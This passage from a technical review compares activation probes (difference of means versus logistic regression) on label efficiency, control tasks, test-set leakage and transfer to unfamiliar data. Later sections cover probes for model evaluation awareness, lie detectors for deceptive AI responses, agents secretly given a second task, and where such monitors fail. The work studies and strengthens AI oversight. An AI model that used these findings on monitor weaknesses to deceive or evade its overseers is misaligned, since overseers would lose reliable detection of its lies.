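*P2LD* (Inoue, 2026) tested training sets as small as four labels. The method takes the change in activation from each layer to the next, reduces it to one PLS component, and combines the components from all layers with a logistic regression. On answers generated by Qwen3-30B, it averaged 0.86 AUROC with four labels, against 0.72 for a neural network that used a single layer. With 32 labels the scores were 0.89 and 0.85, and with 4,000 they were 0.938 and 0.927. This fits the argument that simpler estimates need fewer labels, but the two methods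 also differ in how many layers they use.

Using every layer may account for much of the advantage. When Inoue repeatedly drew 100 labelled answers and chose the neural network's layer by cross-validation, the choice varied widely between draws, and the layer chosen most often wasn't always the best on the test data. A difference of means at one layer has the same problem, so a researcher with few labels may do better with a fixed middle layer or an average over several.

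### How fast fitted probes improve

Using a difference of means instead of a fitted probe can save many labels only if the probe needs many. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) trained linear probes to detect environmental, social and governance topics in company reports and news. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes to predict when a model needs an external tool. The averages below cover four models and three topics in the first study and six models in the second. The second study used 90, 225, 450 and 900 labels.

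| | About 100 labels | About 250 | About 500 | About 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company topics, accuracy | 86% | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| Tool use, AUROC | 0.854 | 0.908 | 0.921 | 0.936 |

Fitted probes therefore work reasonably well with about 100 labels, and most of the later improvement comes by 500. Governance was the hardest topic, with accuracy rising from 81% to 87%. Always answering "no" would score about 73% on it. Neither study tested a difference of means. Hazenoot and colleagues' probe combined classifiers from nearly every layer, so an ordinary logistic regression at one layer might need more labels.

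More varied concepts also require more labels. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained linear probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. On Gemma-3-27B, the median probe for high-stakes situations or harmful replies made half of its total improvement within 22 examples, while a probe for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed 164. When the training and test conversations were of the same kind, 7 to 11 examples were enough for any of the three concepts. Instruction-following needed more because training on one kind of failure, such as an unjustified refusal, helped less with others, such as contradicting a source. A difference of means probably has the same problem, since its averages reflect only the kinds of example that went into them.

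Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared probes on GPT-4o with different numbers of positive examples. One probe was a cheap direction, the top principal component of the differences between pairs of examples. With little data, it did about as well as their most data-efficient fitted probe. With more data, it levelled off below the score from simply asking the model, while the fitted probes kept improving. We would expect this if the cheap direction is easy to estimate but isn't the best one, though a principal component can differ from δ.

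For their most data-efficient probe, they added a question after the text, such as whether the passage contained violence, and trained a logistic regression on the activation at the end of the prompt. This helped most when labels were scarce, so changing the prompt may be a better use of effort than changing the estimator. However, the model has to process the text again with the question attached.

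### When only one class is scarce

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether extra negative examples can make up for a shortage of positive ones. With 1 to 10 spam emails, training on 1,750 ordinary emails instead of an equally small number raised the average AUROC of their five best probes by 0.045. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the extra ordinary emails made no difference to that average.

For a difference of means, part of this benefit comes from a smaller error in δ. With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the variance of that error is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀. This sum is 0.4 with five of each and 0.2006 with five positives and 1,750 negatives, about the same as with ten of each. Extra negatives can therefore at most halve the variance, because the average of the five positives remains uncertain.

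Extra negatives could help LDA more. If the two classes have the same covariance, a researcher can estimate Σ almost entirely from the negatives and use the few positives only for their average. Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't test this, and leave both LDA and difference-in-means to future work. The closest method they tried uses cosine similarity to compare an activation with each class average. It performed much worse when they added many synthetic positives written by a language model, possibly because repetitive examples pulled the class average away from the average for real spam.

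### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains both a difference of means and a logistic regression on the same activations at several sizes between 10 and 1,000 labels. There is no gap in the AxBench result at 144 labels and a large one in the hallucination results at 3,300 or more. The tasks and models also differ, so we can't attribute the change to the number of labels. The crossover between 200 and 500 labels is for three-component PLS, and δ alone could fall behind with fewer labels.

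A researcher can compare the two methods on her own data with almost no extra computation, since both use the same stored activations. The size of the test set limits how small a gap she can detect. With 100 positive and 100 negative test examples, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough to detect a gap like the 0.118 in the hallucination experiments, but usually not a gap of 0.01.

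## Controls to run before trusting a score

A difference of means and a logistic regression can both score 0.95 on the same test set while detecting something other than the intended property, such as the length of the text. The researcher should start with control tasks and random directions, because they need only activations she has already stored. She should then reread the texts to look for other explanations for the score, and finally check that the test data didn't influence any of her choices.

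### Control tasks

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on two tasks using activations from ELMo, an older language model. The real task was to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever that word occurred. The activations contain no information about these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

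| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network's 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can memorise a tag for each word can get many of the real tags right from the word alone. The control task shows that the network could have done this on the real task, but doesn't prove that it did.

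A probe fails this check when its control score comes close to its real score. On a harder task, finding grammatical links between words, the neural network probe scored 92.3% with real labels and 93.0% with random ones. A smaller hidden layer raised its selectivity (the real score minus the control score) on parts of speech to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting, didn't reliably help.

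Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

Truth probes need a different control, because each statement usually appears only once. If we shuffle the labels, no probe can predict them for new statements, so the test AUROC should be about 0.5 however flexible the probe is. A clearly higher score would suggest that information has leaked from the training set to the test set. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences ten times, and average accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the baseline. To measure memorisation, a researcher could give each city a random label, use it for every statement about that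 city, and test on new statements about the same cities.

A difference of means has less room to memorise, because it can't adjust its weights to fit particular examples. Suppose activations vary equally in k directions and hardly at all in the rest, and we give n examples random labels. The difference of means then separates its own training examples by about

d′ = 2√(k/n).

With k = 100 and 10,000 examples, d′ is 0.2 and the training AUROC is 0.56. With 100 examples, d′ is 2 and the training AUROC is 0.92, so even this simple method needs fresh test examples. But more data doesn't protect it from confounds, such as a difference in average length between true and false statements.

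### Random directions

A random direction is as likely to score below 50% as above it, but it usually scores above 50% once we use labels to choose its sign. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested untrained CCS probes with random weights. With the sign set from the test labels, they averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Roger concluded that researchers should compare CCS with random probes instead of with 50%. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

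Luck alone can't produce 75% on a large test set. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, explains why an arbitrary direction can carry real information. Averaged over random directions, the squared separation is approximately

d′² ≈ ‖δ‖² / tr(Σ),

where tr(Σ) is the within-class variance added up over all coordinates. Suppose the class averages are two standard deviations apart. If activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions, a typical d′ is 2/√4,096, or 0.03, and the AUROC is 0.51. If nearly all the variation, including the gap between the classes, lies in 25 directions, d′ is 2/√25, or 0.4, and the AUROC is 0.61. In the models that Noël tested, random directions averaged 0.599 at a single layer, against a predicted 0.570.

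Random directions are a fair baseline only if they get the same help from labels as the real probe. In particular, the researcher should choose each random direction's sign on the same data as the real probe's. Mallen and colleagues, who included a random baseline in their comparison of probing methods, chose the signs of their label-free probes on the kind of data used to build them, not on the unfamiliar data used to test them. The researcher should also draw many random directions, because a single one can't show how often a random direction would score as well as the real probe.

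Noël also used a stricter baseline, which keeps the original examples but randomises the labels within each pair. He applied it to published directions for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Each direction was an average of differences between paired activations. Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging, so that the result no longer pointed towards "test", and repeated this 200 times. The published score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, and Noël scored the scrambled directions the same way. Across four models and two prompt formats, the scrambled directions' average score was between 70% and 116% of the published score.

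Qwen2.5-7B clearly failed this control. Its published score was 0.190, below the scrambled directions' average of 0.220 with one prompt format and 0.203 with the other. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score was 0.211 and this baseline was 0.148 or 0.206, so the result depended on a formatting choice that the original study's files don't record. No model beat the baseline by two standard deviations with both formats.

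Random projections are a different test, despite the similar name. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compresses activations into 64 random dimensions and then trains a probe on them. It notes that these dimensions retain some of the original information, so the probe's score isn't a chance baseline.

### Rival explanations

A probe that beats random directions has found a real difference between the classes, but it may not be the intended one. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for such unintended differences in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They built difference-in-means directions for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including one from questions about whether the model was being tested, paired with "yes" and "no" answers. They used this direction to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in an existing dataset. Noël later trained a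 classifier on the same dataset using only word counts.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means direction | 0.816 |
| Random vector with matching statistics | 0.517 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.993 |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded from the first four results that the direction reflects evaluation awareness and not spurious correlations. The word counts undermine that conclusion, because a dataset that they can separate almost perfectly can't show whether a direction tracks evaluation or wording. The test prompts in this dataset are multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones are real user requests, so words such as "choice" and "would" distinguish them. The word-count classifier had the advantage of training on labels from this dataset, so its higher score doesn't make it a better detector than the direction.

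The direction also classified as test-like every prompt in an insider-trading test and 94% of those in a test of deliberate underperformance. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that safety tests look artificial to models, but a direction that detects formatting could produce the same figures.

**Format and length.** Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether formatting explains probe results. She trained a logistic regression probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests of matching length, then had a language model rewrite the ordinary requests as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. When she changed the requests to an academic tone but kept their structure, it classified almost none of them as evaluations. Training on both formats in both classes cut the error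 on reformatted requests to 7.2%. However, that probe's training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise the sources.

Matching lengths doesn't rule out formatting as an explanation, but it is still worth doing. When lengths can't match, a researcher can replace the relevant content with random text of the same length and see how much of the effect remains. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends this control for measuring how examples in a prompt shift a model's activations. It requires one extra forward pass per example.

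**The answer symbol.** Suppose 80% of true statements end in "Yes" and 80% of false ones end in "No". A probe that detects only the last word will have an AUROC of 0.80. To expose the problem, calculate the AUROC separately for statements with each ending, and it will be 0.5 for both. Nguyen and colleagues avoided a similar bias by balancing the answer letters A and B in their training data. Mallen and colleagues used LEACE to remove all linear information about the answer token before fitting their label-free probes.

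**Text probability.** A researcher can get the model's log probability for each text from the same forward pass and compute its AUROC, as she would for a probe. If it is close to the probe's AUROC, she needs examples that are true but improbable or false but probable. Negating statements can produce such examples, as it did with Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities. She needs other examples to separate truth from the answer that a prompt tells the model to give.

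A direction's score can depend on how the prompts used to build it are worded, so a researcher who wants to compare models should build directions from several wordings and report all the scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* matched its 16 pairs of prompts in style, length and topic, and kept them separate from the test data, but there are many ways to write such pairs. Noël put identical tasks into 36 combinations of test-like and ordinary framings. Two directions from the same combination but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, whereas directions from different combinations had a cosine of only 0.37. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the framing.

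### Leakage from the test set

Even a useless probe can score well if the researcher uses the test set to choose its layer. Suppose she has 10 true and 10 false test statements, and her direction has a real AUROC of 0.5 at every layer. The standard error of each measured AUROC is

√((10 + 10 + 1) / (12 × 10 × 10)) = 0.132.

If the errors at 32 layers are independent, the highest will be about 2.07 standard errors above average, so the best layer will appear to have an AUROC of 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.132, or 0.77. Reversing any direction that scores below 0.5 will raise the best score to about 0.80.

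| Test statements, half true | One layer chosen in advance | Best of 4 independent layers | Best of 32 independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Picking the best of 32 layers usually inflates the score less than it would if the layers were independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their errors are correlated. In one set of 15 models, Noël estimated that picking the best layer was like choosing among 4 to 44.5 independent layers.

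Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers on the same dataset that gave them 0.816. They tested the random vector only at that layer, so its score didn't benefit from picking the best of 80. This selection probably explains little of the result, though. The dataset has 400 prompts, so the standard error is about 0.02 if the classes are equal in size. Even if all 80 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, choosing the best would add only about 0.05. The overlap between evaluation and wording is a more serious problem for this study.

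Which layer scores best is even less reliable than the score itself. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%. Resampling like this is needed to support a claim that a concept "peaks" at a particular layer.

Choosing a threshold after seeing the answers causes the same problem for accuracy, though not for AUROC. In the earlier example with five statements about cities, it got one more statement right. Nguyen and colleagues chose their threshold on the dataset used for the AUROC and kept it fixed on other datasets, which makes the accuracies on those other datasets more trustworthy.

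The remedy is to choose the layer, sign, threshold and penalty on validation data and use the test set once. If there are too few examples for a separate validation set, the researcher can make these choices by cross-validation within the training set. When sentences are made from templates, splitting the data by template keeps related examples in the same set. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) generates sentences from 340 contexts, such as a profession in a particular sentence frame, and never puts the same context in both training and test data.

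### What to report

The same list applies to a difference of means and a fitted probe:

- the test score, its standard error and the number of test examples in each class;
- every layer, token position and setting tried, and the data used to choose among them, including the sign and threshold;
- the score on a control task or with shuffled labels;
- the average and spread of scores for many random directions, with the same choice of layer and sign as the real probe;
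- the scores of text length, the answer symbol, log probability and a text-only classifier on the same test set;
- the exact prompts and formatting, with a separate score for each wording.

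## How each kind of probe holds up on unfamiliar data

A probe can pass every control on its own test set and still fail on a kind of text missing from its training data. Many researchers prefer a difference of means when they expect such a shift, because they think it generalises better than logistic regression. The two-dimensional example in which the covariance changed sign shows how it can generalise better when the mean difference stays the same. If the mean difference changes, either kind of probe can lose accuracy or rank the classes backwards.

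### Alice and Bob

Some of the early evidence for the difference of means came from the "quirky" models that Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" appears. In the addition task, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts an answer if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one. For 23 + 45, the model accepts 78 with "Bob" in the prompt and 68 with "Alice".

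The researchers train a probe on Alice's prompts and test it on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the answer the model will give are the same, so the training data can't show which one the probe detects. On Bob's prompts they differ, so a probe that tracks correctness will still score 68 above 78, while one that tracks the model's output will score 78 higher.

The first version of the study, from December 2023, used a single dataset of arithmetic questions. Difference-in-means reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression. In the 2024 version, which covers 12 datasets and eight base models, difference-in-means no longer outperforms logistic regression.

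Its hardest test also changes the difficulty of the questions. Mallen and colleagues train probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and test them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can label only easy questions but need answers to hard ones. The results are given as the share of a performance gap that each probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

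The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts, which averages 0.53. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, which averages 0.87. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 therefore recovers half of the gap.

| Method | All datasets | Five arithmetic datasets | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
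| Difference-in-means | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| LDA | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

The last two columns are simple averages of the scores for individual datasets. They leave out the datasets on capitals and authors, where the floor and ceiling are so close that the ratio is mostly noise.

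The two methods tie overall, since a difference of 0.01 in the recovered gap is about 0.003 AUROC. But difference-in-means leads on all five arithmetic datasets, and logistic regression leads on the other four, which cover subjects such as science questions and the sentiment of reviews. The 2023 result therefore probably held for arithmetic but not for other kinds of question.

Using contrast pairs made more difference overall than switching between these two methods. It raised logistic regression from 0.68 to 0.75, although some of that gain may come from giving the probe two activations per question instead of one.

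The correct answers are still easy to read from the activations on Bob's prompts. A logistic regression trained on those prompts with correct labels reached an AUROC of about 0.86 on the hard questions, almost the same as on Alice's. The transferred probes lose accuracy because their directions don't fit the new prompts well.

### Why negation can reverse a probe

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on statements such as "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is in Australia" (false). The true statements all pair a city with a country that the model associates with it, so the probe may detect association instead of truth. Negated statements can distinguish the two, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true even though it pairs Paris with the wrong country.

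Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, model this with two directions. In a simplified form, the activation for a statement is

μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, has the same effect in both kinds of statement. The effect of t_P reverses under negation. For statements about cities, the product τp is +1 exactly when the statement names the right country, so t_P behaves like a direction for association.

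If all the training statements are affirmative, their mean difference is 2(t_G + t_P). Among negated statements it is 2(t_G − t_P). Scoring the negated statements along the affirmative direction therefore gives a gap between the class averages of

4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

If t_P is longer than t_G, the gap is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

For example, let t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 2) and μ = 0. The direction learned from affirmative statements is then (1, 2).

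| Statement | Truth | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The AUROC along (1, 2) is 1 on the affirmative statements and 0 on the negated ones. If t_P were (0, 0.5), the learned direction would be (1, 0.5) and would rank all four statements correctly.

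Logistic regression has the same problem. With Gaussian noise, its ideal direction gives a gap on negated statements proportional to

t_GᵀΣ⁻¹t_G − t_PᵀΣ⁻¹t_P.

The comparison now depends on each feature's noise as well as its length. Logistic regression will do better than δ if association is the noisier feature and worse if truth is. The affirmative statements contain no information about which feature it should use.

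Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained logistic probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, using affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4, these probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

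The two-direction model explains the change. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional structure Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 reflects a transition within the model and isn't a universal property of how models represent truth.

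The Earliest Informative Layer rule can pick a layer where a probe fails on unfamiliar data, because AUROC on familiar data does not reveal the failure. A probe trained only on affirmative statements is almost perfect on familiar data from layer 4, so the rule would pick a layer at or near 4, where the probe gets negated statements backwards.

### Two remedies for negation

One remedy is to train on statements together with their opposites, as Marks and Tegmark did with their statements about cities. If a share q of the training statements in each class is affirmative, the mean difference is

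2t_G + 2(2q − 1)t_P.

The second term disappears when q is one half. A few negated examples may not be enough for a difference of means to rank negated statements correctly. In the example with t_P = (0, 2), a training set with 10% negated statements gives the direction (1, 1.6), which still scores false negated statements above true ones. The ranking is correct only when more than 37.5% of the training statements are negated.

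Logistic regression can make better use of a small share of negated examples than δ can. Mixing negated and non-negated statements makes the second coordinate vary within each class, and the covariance correction reduces its weight. If each coordinate also has independent noise with a variance of 0.25 and 10% of the statements are negated, LDA gives the direction (4, 0.95), which ranks the average true negated statement above the average false one. A fitted probe may therefore generalise better than δ once the training set includes some relevant examples.

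The other remedy, from Bürger and colleagues, estimates truth and polarity separately. A least-squares fit to the formula above can give separate estimates of t_G and t_P even when affirmative and negated statements aren't equally common. The researcher then classifies statements using a truth direction and a polarity direction. The method needs a polarity label for every training statement, but these labels are easy to produce for simple sentences.

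Neither remedy works for every distribution shift. Separating truth from polarity helps only when the unwanted feature reverses under negation, and moving to a later layer doesn't always help. The medical probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* worked best in the upper half of each network, but they still tended to classify correct sentences containing an explicit negation as incorrect.

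### More steps and different instructions

The quirky-model test makes questions harder without changing the type of task, whereas Poulis and colleagues add steps to the reasoning. One of their tasks uses statements that exactly two cities in a list of two are in a given country, and a harder version uses a list of five. On the five-city statements, a probe trained on two-city statements scored 0.57, and one trained on five-city statements scored 0.82. The model can judge a two-city statement by checking two facts, without counting, so the easier task may not require the computation that the harder one does.

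Probes can transfer better between quite different subjects than from easy to hard examples, so similarity of subject is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", averaged 0.96 on statements about cities, including negated statements and ones that joined two facts.

The wording of the prompt also changes the direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by a question asking whether they were correct. For simple facts, the two versions gave nearly perpendicular directions in the early and middle layers. With the question included, probes trained on one-step sums averaged 1.0 on the city statements, and those trained on two-step sums averaged 0.96. Adding such a question to both the training and test prompts may therefore improve transfer more than changing the estimator.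 These experiments used only logistic probes, so they don't show whether a difference of means would benefit as much.

### Medical questions in other styles and from other exams

The medical study compares the two estimators directly. It used 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each question in four styles, with a correct and an incorrect answer. The study trained probes on 400 questions in textbook style. The table gives the average AUROC across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

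| Style of test question | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 |
| Average | 0.721 | 0.724 |

The exception is clinical notes, where the difference of means was better in all four models. These notes use shorthand such as "Most common etiology R-sided HF?"

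The scores for the three unfamiliar styles in this table include results on rewrites of the training questions. On new questions only, changing the style lowered the score by an average of 0.095 for logistic regression and 0.075 for the difference of means. Both methods ended up near 0.68 because the difference of means started about 0.02 lower. The final score is a better basis for choosing between them than the size of the drop, which can be small simply because a probe started with lower accuracy.

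The researchers suggest that the L2 penalty made logistic regression depend too much on textbook style. This is unlikely, because a stronger penalty turns the direction towards δ. Their penalty was also weak, since C = 1 with 800 training examples gives an α of about 0.001. Logistic regression more likely corrected for correlations specific to textbook prose, in which case a stronger penalty might have helped.

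The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of estimator. Logistic regression's loss of 0.095 was measured at the best layer for each model and style, and finding that layer requires labelled examples in that style. Choosing one layer per model using only textbook questions raised the loss to 0.160.

Changing the exam lowered scores more than changing the style. Logistic regression's score fell by only 0.03 on medical specialties missing from the training data, but by 0.12 on the medical questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The average score on MedMCQA was 0.561, not far above guessing.

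When the researchers rewrote 100 of the MedMCQA questions as longer patient cases but left the answers unchanged, the AUROC was 0.559, so the wording of the questions wasn't the main problem. When Claude rewrote both questions and answers in the textbook style used for training, the AUROC rose to 0.727. This suggests that the probe depended partly on how the answers were written, either by the exam's writers or by Claude. Probes trained on some of the rewritten MedMCQA questions scored 0.766 on the rest, so the activations contained usable information.

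A probe's best threshold can also vary even when its AUROC is stable. For one of the models, the best threshold on the probe's probability ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

The results are worse when the new data contain a different kind of lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and deceptive chat responses. For their main comparison they used only fabrications, meaning direct false claims. They then tested the probes on four kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B:

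- in the convincing game, the model misrepresents itself, for example as human;
- in the gender secret, a fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender;
- in the harmful choice, it gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject;
- in the knowledge denial, it claims not to know how to do something hazardous.

Each cell gives the AUROC at a layer 20% of the way through the network and then at one 66% of the way through.

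| Test | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Probe fitted within the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.62, 0.44 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.44, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harmful choice | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.62, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Knowledge denial | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.19 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

Logistic regression leads overall only because of its result on the convincing game. On the other three tests, it averages 0.36 and the difference of means averages 0.37. The results therefore do not support the claim that the difference of means generalises better, and they give only narrow support to the claim that logistic regression does.

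The probe that averaged 0.93 had two advantages. Moustafa and colleagues trained it on half of each test set and tested it on the other half, and it used different activations, taken after a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive. A probe with the same estimator and follow-up activations, but trained on DolusChat, averaged 0.41. Training on the kinds of lie in the test set therefore raised the average by 0.52, while switching estimators changed it by 0.06. Some of the 0.52 may come from shortcuts, because the two halves of a test set can share prompts or formatting that help to identify the lies.

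### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

An AUROC well below 0.5 means the direction points the wrong way, so reversing one that scores 0.13 would give 0.87. Without that reversal, such a probe is worse than no monitor. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.13 means the average lie scores 1.59 standard deviations below the average honest response, and a threshold that flagged 10% of honest responses would catch about 0.2% of lies. In the experiment, logistic regression with the default threshold caught at most 1% of the lies in the knowledge-denial test.

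Reversing the direction helps only if the operator knows it is backwards, which requires labelled examples of the new kind of data. It would also make the probe wrong on data where the original sign was right. Logistic regression scored 0.84 on the convincing game and 0.13 on the knowledge denial at the same layer, so no single sign works for both. The average of 0.47 doesn't show this because it combines tests where the probe worked with tests where it was reversed. An AUROC near 0.47 on one small test set, by contrast, may just be due to chance.

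Moustafa and colleagues interpret the low scores as "anti-transfer" and conclude that the model's representation of a fabrication is inverted when it falsely denies hazardous knowledge, but the scores alone don't establish this. A probe trained on fabrications might detect whether a response makes specific claims. In the knowledge-denial test, the lies withhold information and the honest responses admit to having it, so such a probe would rate the honest responses as more deceptive even if the model's representation of lying were not inverted. The reversal under negation has the same form. Probes trained on omissions did best on the knowledge-denial test, which also fits this explanation.

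### Whether data matters more than the estimator

In these experiments, the data affected accuracy more than the choice of estimator did. The estimators differed by about 0.003 AUROC on the quirky models, by 0.003 on average in the medical study and by 0.06 on the unfamiliar lies. Changing the exam lowered AUROC by 0.12 to 0.21, and training on the right kind of lie raised it by up to 0.52. The estimator still matters in some cases. For example, the difference of means did better on clinical notes and much worse on the convincing game.

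Some changes to the training data make little difference, however. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on about 200 simple facts at a time and tested them on ten deception datasets. The subject and structure of the facts explained only 2.5% of the variation in the probes' performance. This is consistent with the small drop in performance when the medical specialty changes. Replacing facts about animals with facts about cities is therefore unlikely to help much in detecting a model that conceals what it knows.

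Training on a mixture, an obvious choice when the new data is unknown, gives uneven results. In the medical study, training on all four styles raised scores on the three unfamiliar ones by 0.061 on average. Across all four styles, the mixture scored 0.729, almost the same as the 0.728 from training on patient-style questions alone. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, the mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best training set, and at the earlier layer it was the worst.

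A linear probe trained on several kinds of lie is a compromise between them. Suppose two kinds have perpendicular mean differences of equal length, and the activations vary equally in every direction. A difference of means trained on an equal mixture points at 45 degrees to both, so it achieves 71% of the ideal separation on each. This is worse than training only on the kind being tested, but better than training only on the other kind. If the two mean differences point in opposite directions, they cancel and leave the probe no direction to use.

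More flexible probes have done better when trained on larger mixtures of data. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, labelled by whether they contain a knowing falsehood. They tested their probes on AI agents that had secretly been told to carry out a second task. Accuracy improved with more training examples in all three models for which they varied the amount. Every training set drew equally on all 28 families, so these results show that more examples from a varied mixture help, but not how much the variety itself contributes.

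Results on models with hidden beliefs also suggest that richer training can improve transfer. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that probes that detected lies told on instruction did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues later got high accuracy in the same setting, but they changed the probe's architecture as well as the data, so the improvement may not come from the data alone.

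FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the 28-family dataset, followed it with *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic dataset of realistic AI-agent tasks in several domains. FAR.AI uses the new dataset to train probes and to test probes trained on the earlier dataset. Testing the earlier probes on new data is a better test of transfer than randomly splitting the earlier dataset, because a random split puts examples from every family in both the training and test data.

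*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used a lie detector to decide which responses to send to trusted reviewers during training. Undetected deception fell from 34% with a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% with a 405-billion-parameter one, but the method was brittle when the detector's training data didn't cover the data used to train the model.

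A researcher with several sources of labelled data can estimate these risks before deployment by holding out each source in turn, training the probe on the others and testing it on the held-out source. An AUROC well below 0.5 on any source suggests that more data of the existing kinds may not fix the problem, and that she needs labelled examples that have the unwanted feature without the intended property, or the reverse.

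## Testing whether the model uses the direction

An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction, so a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes. Steering adds the direction to the activations to test whether this is sufficient to change the answer. Ablation removes the direction to test whether it is necessary for the answer. A difference of means has an advantage over logistic regression in both tests, partly because of how it is calculated.

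### The normalised indirect effect

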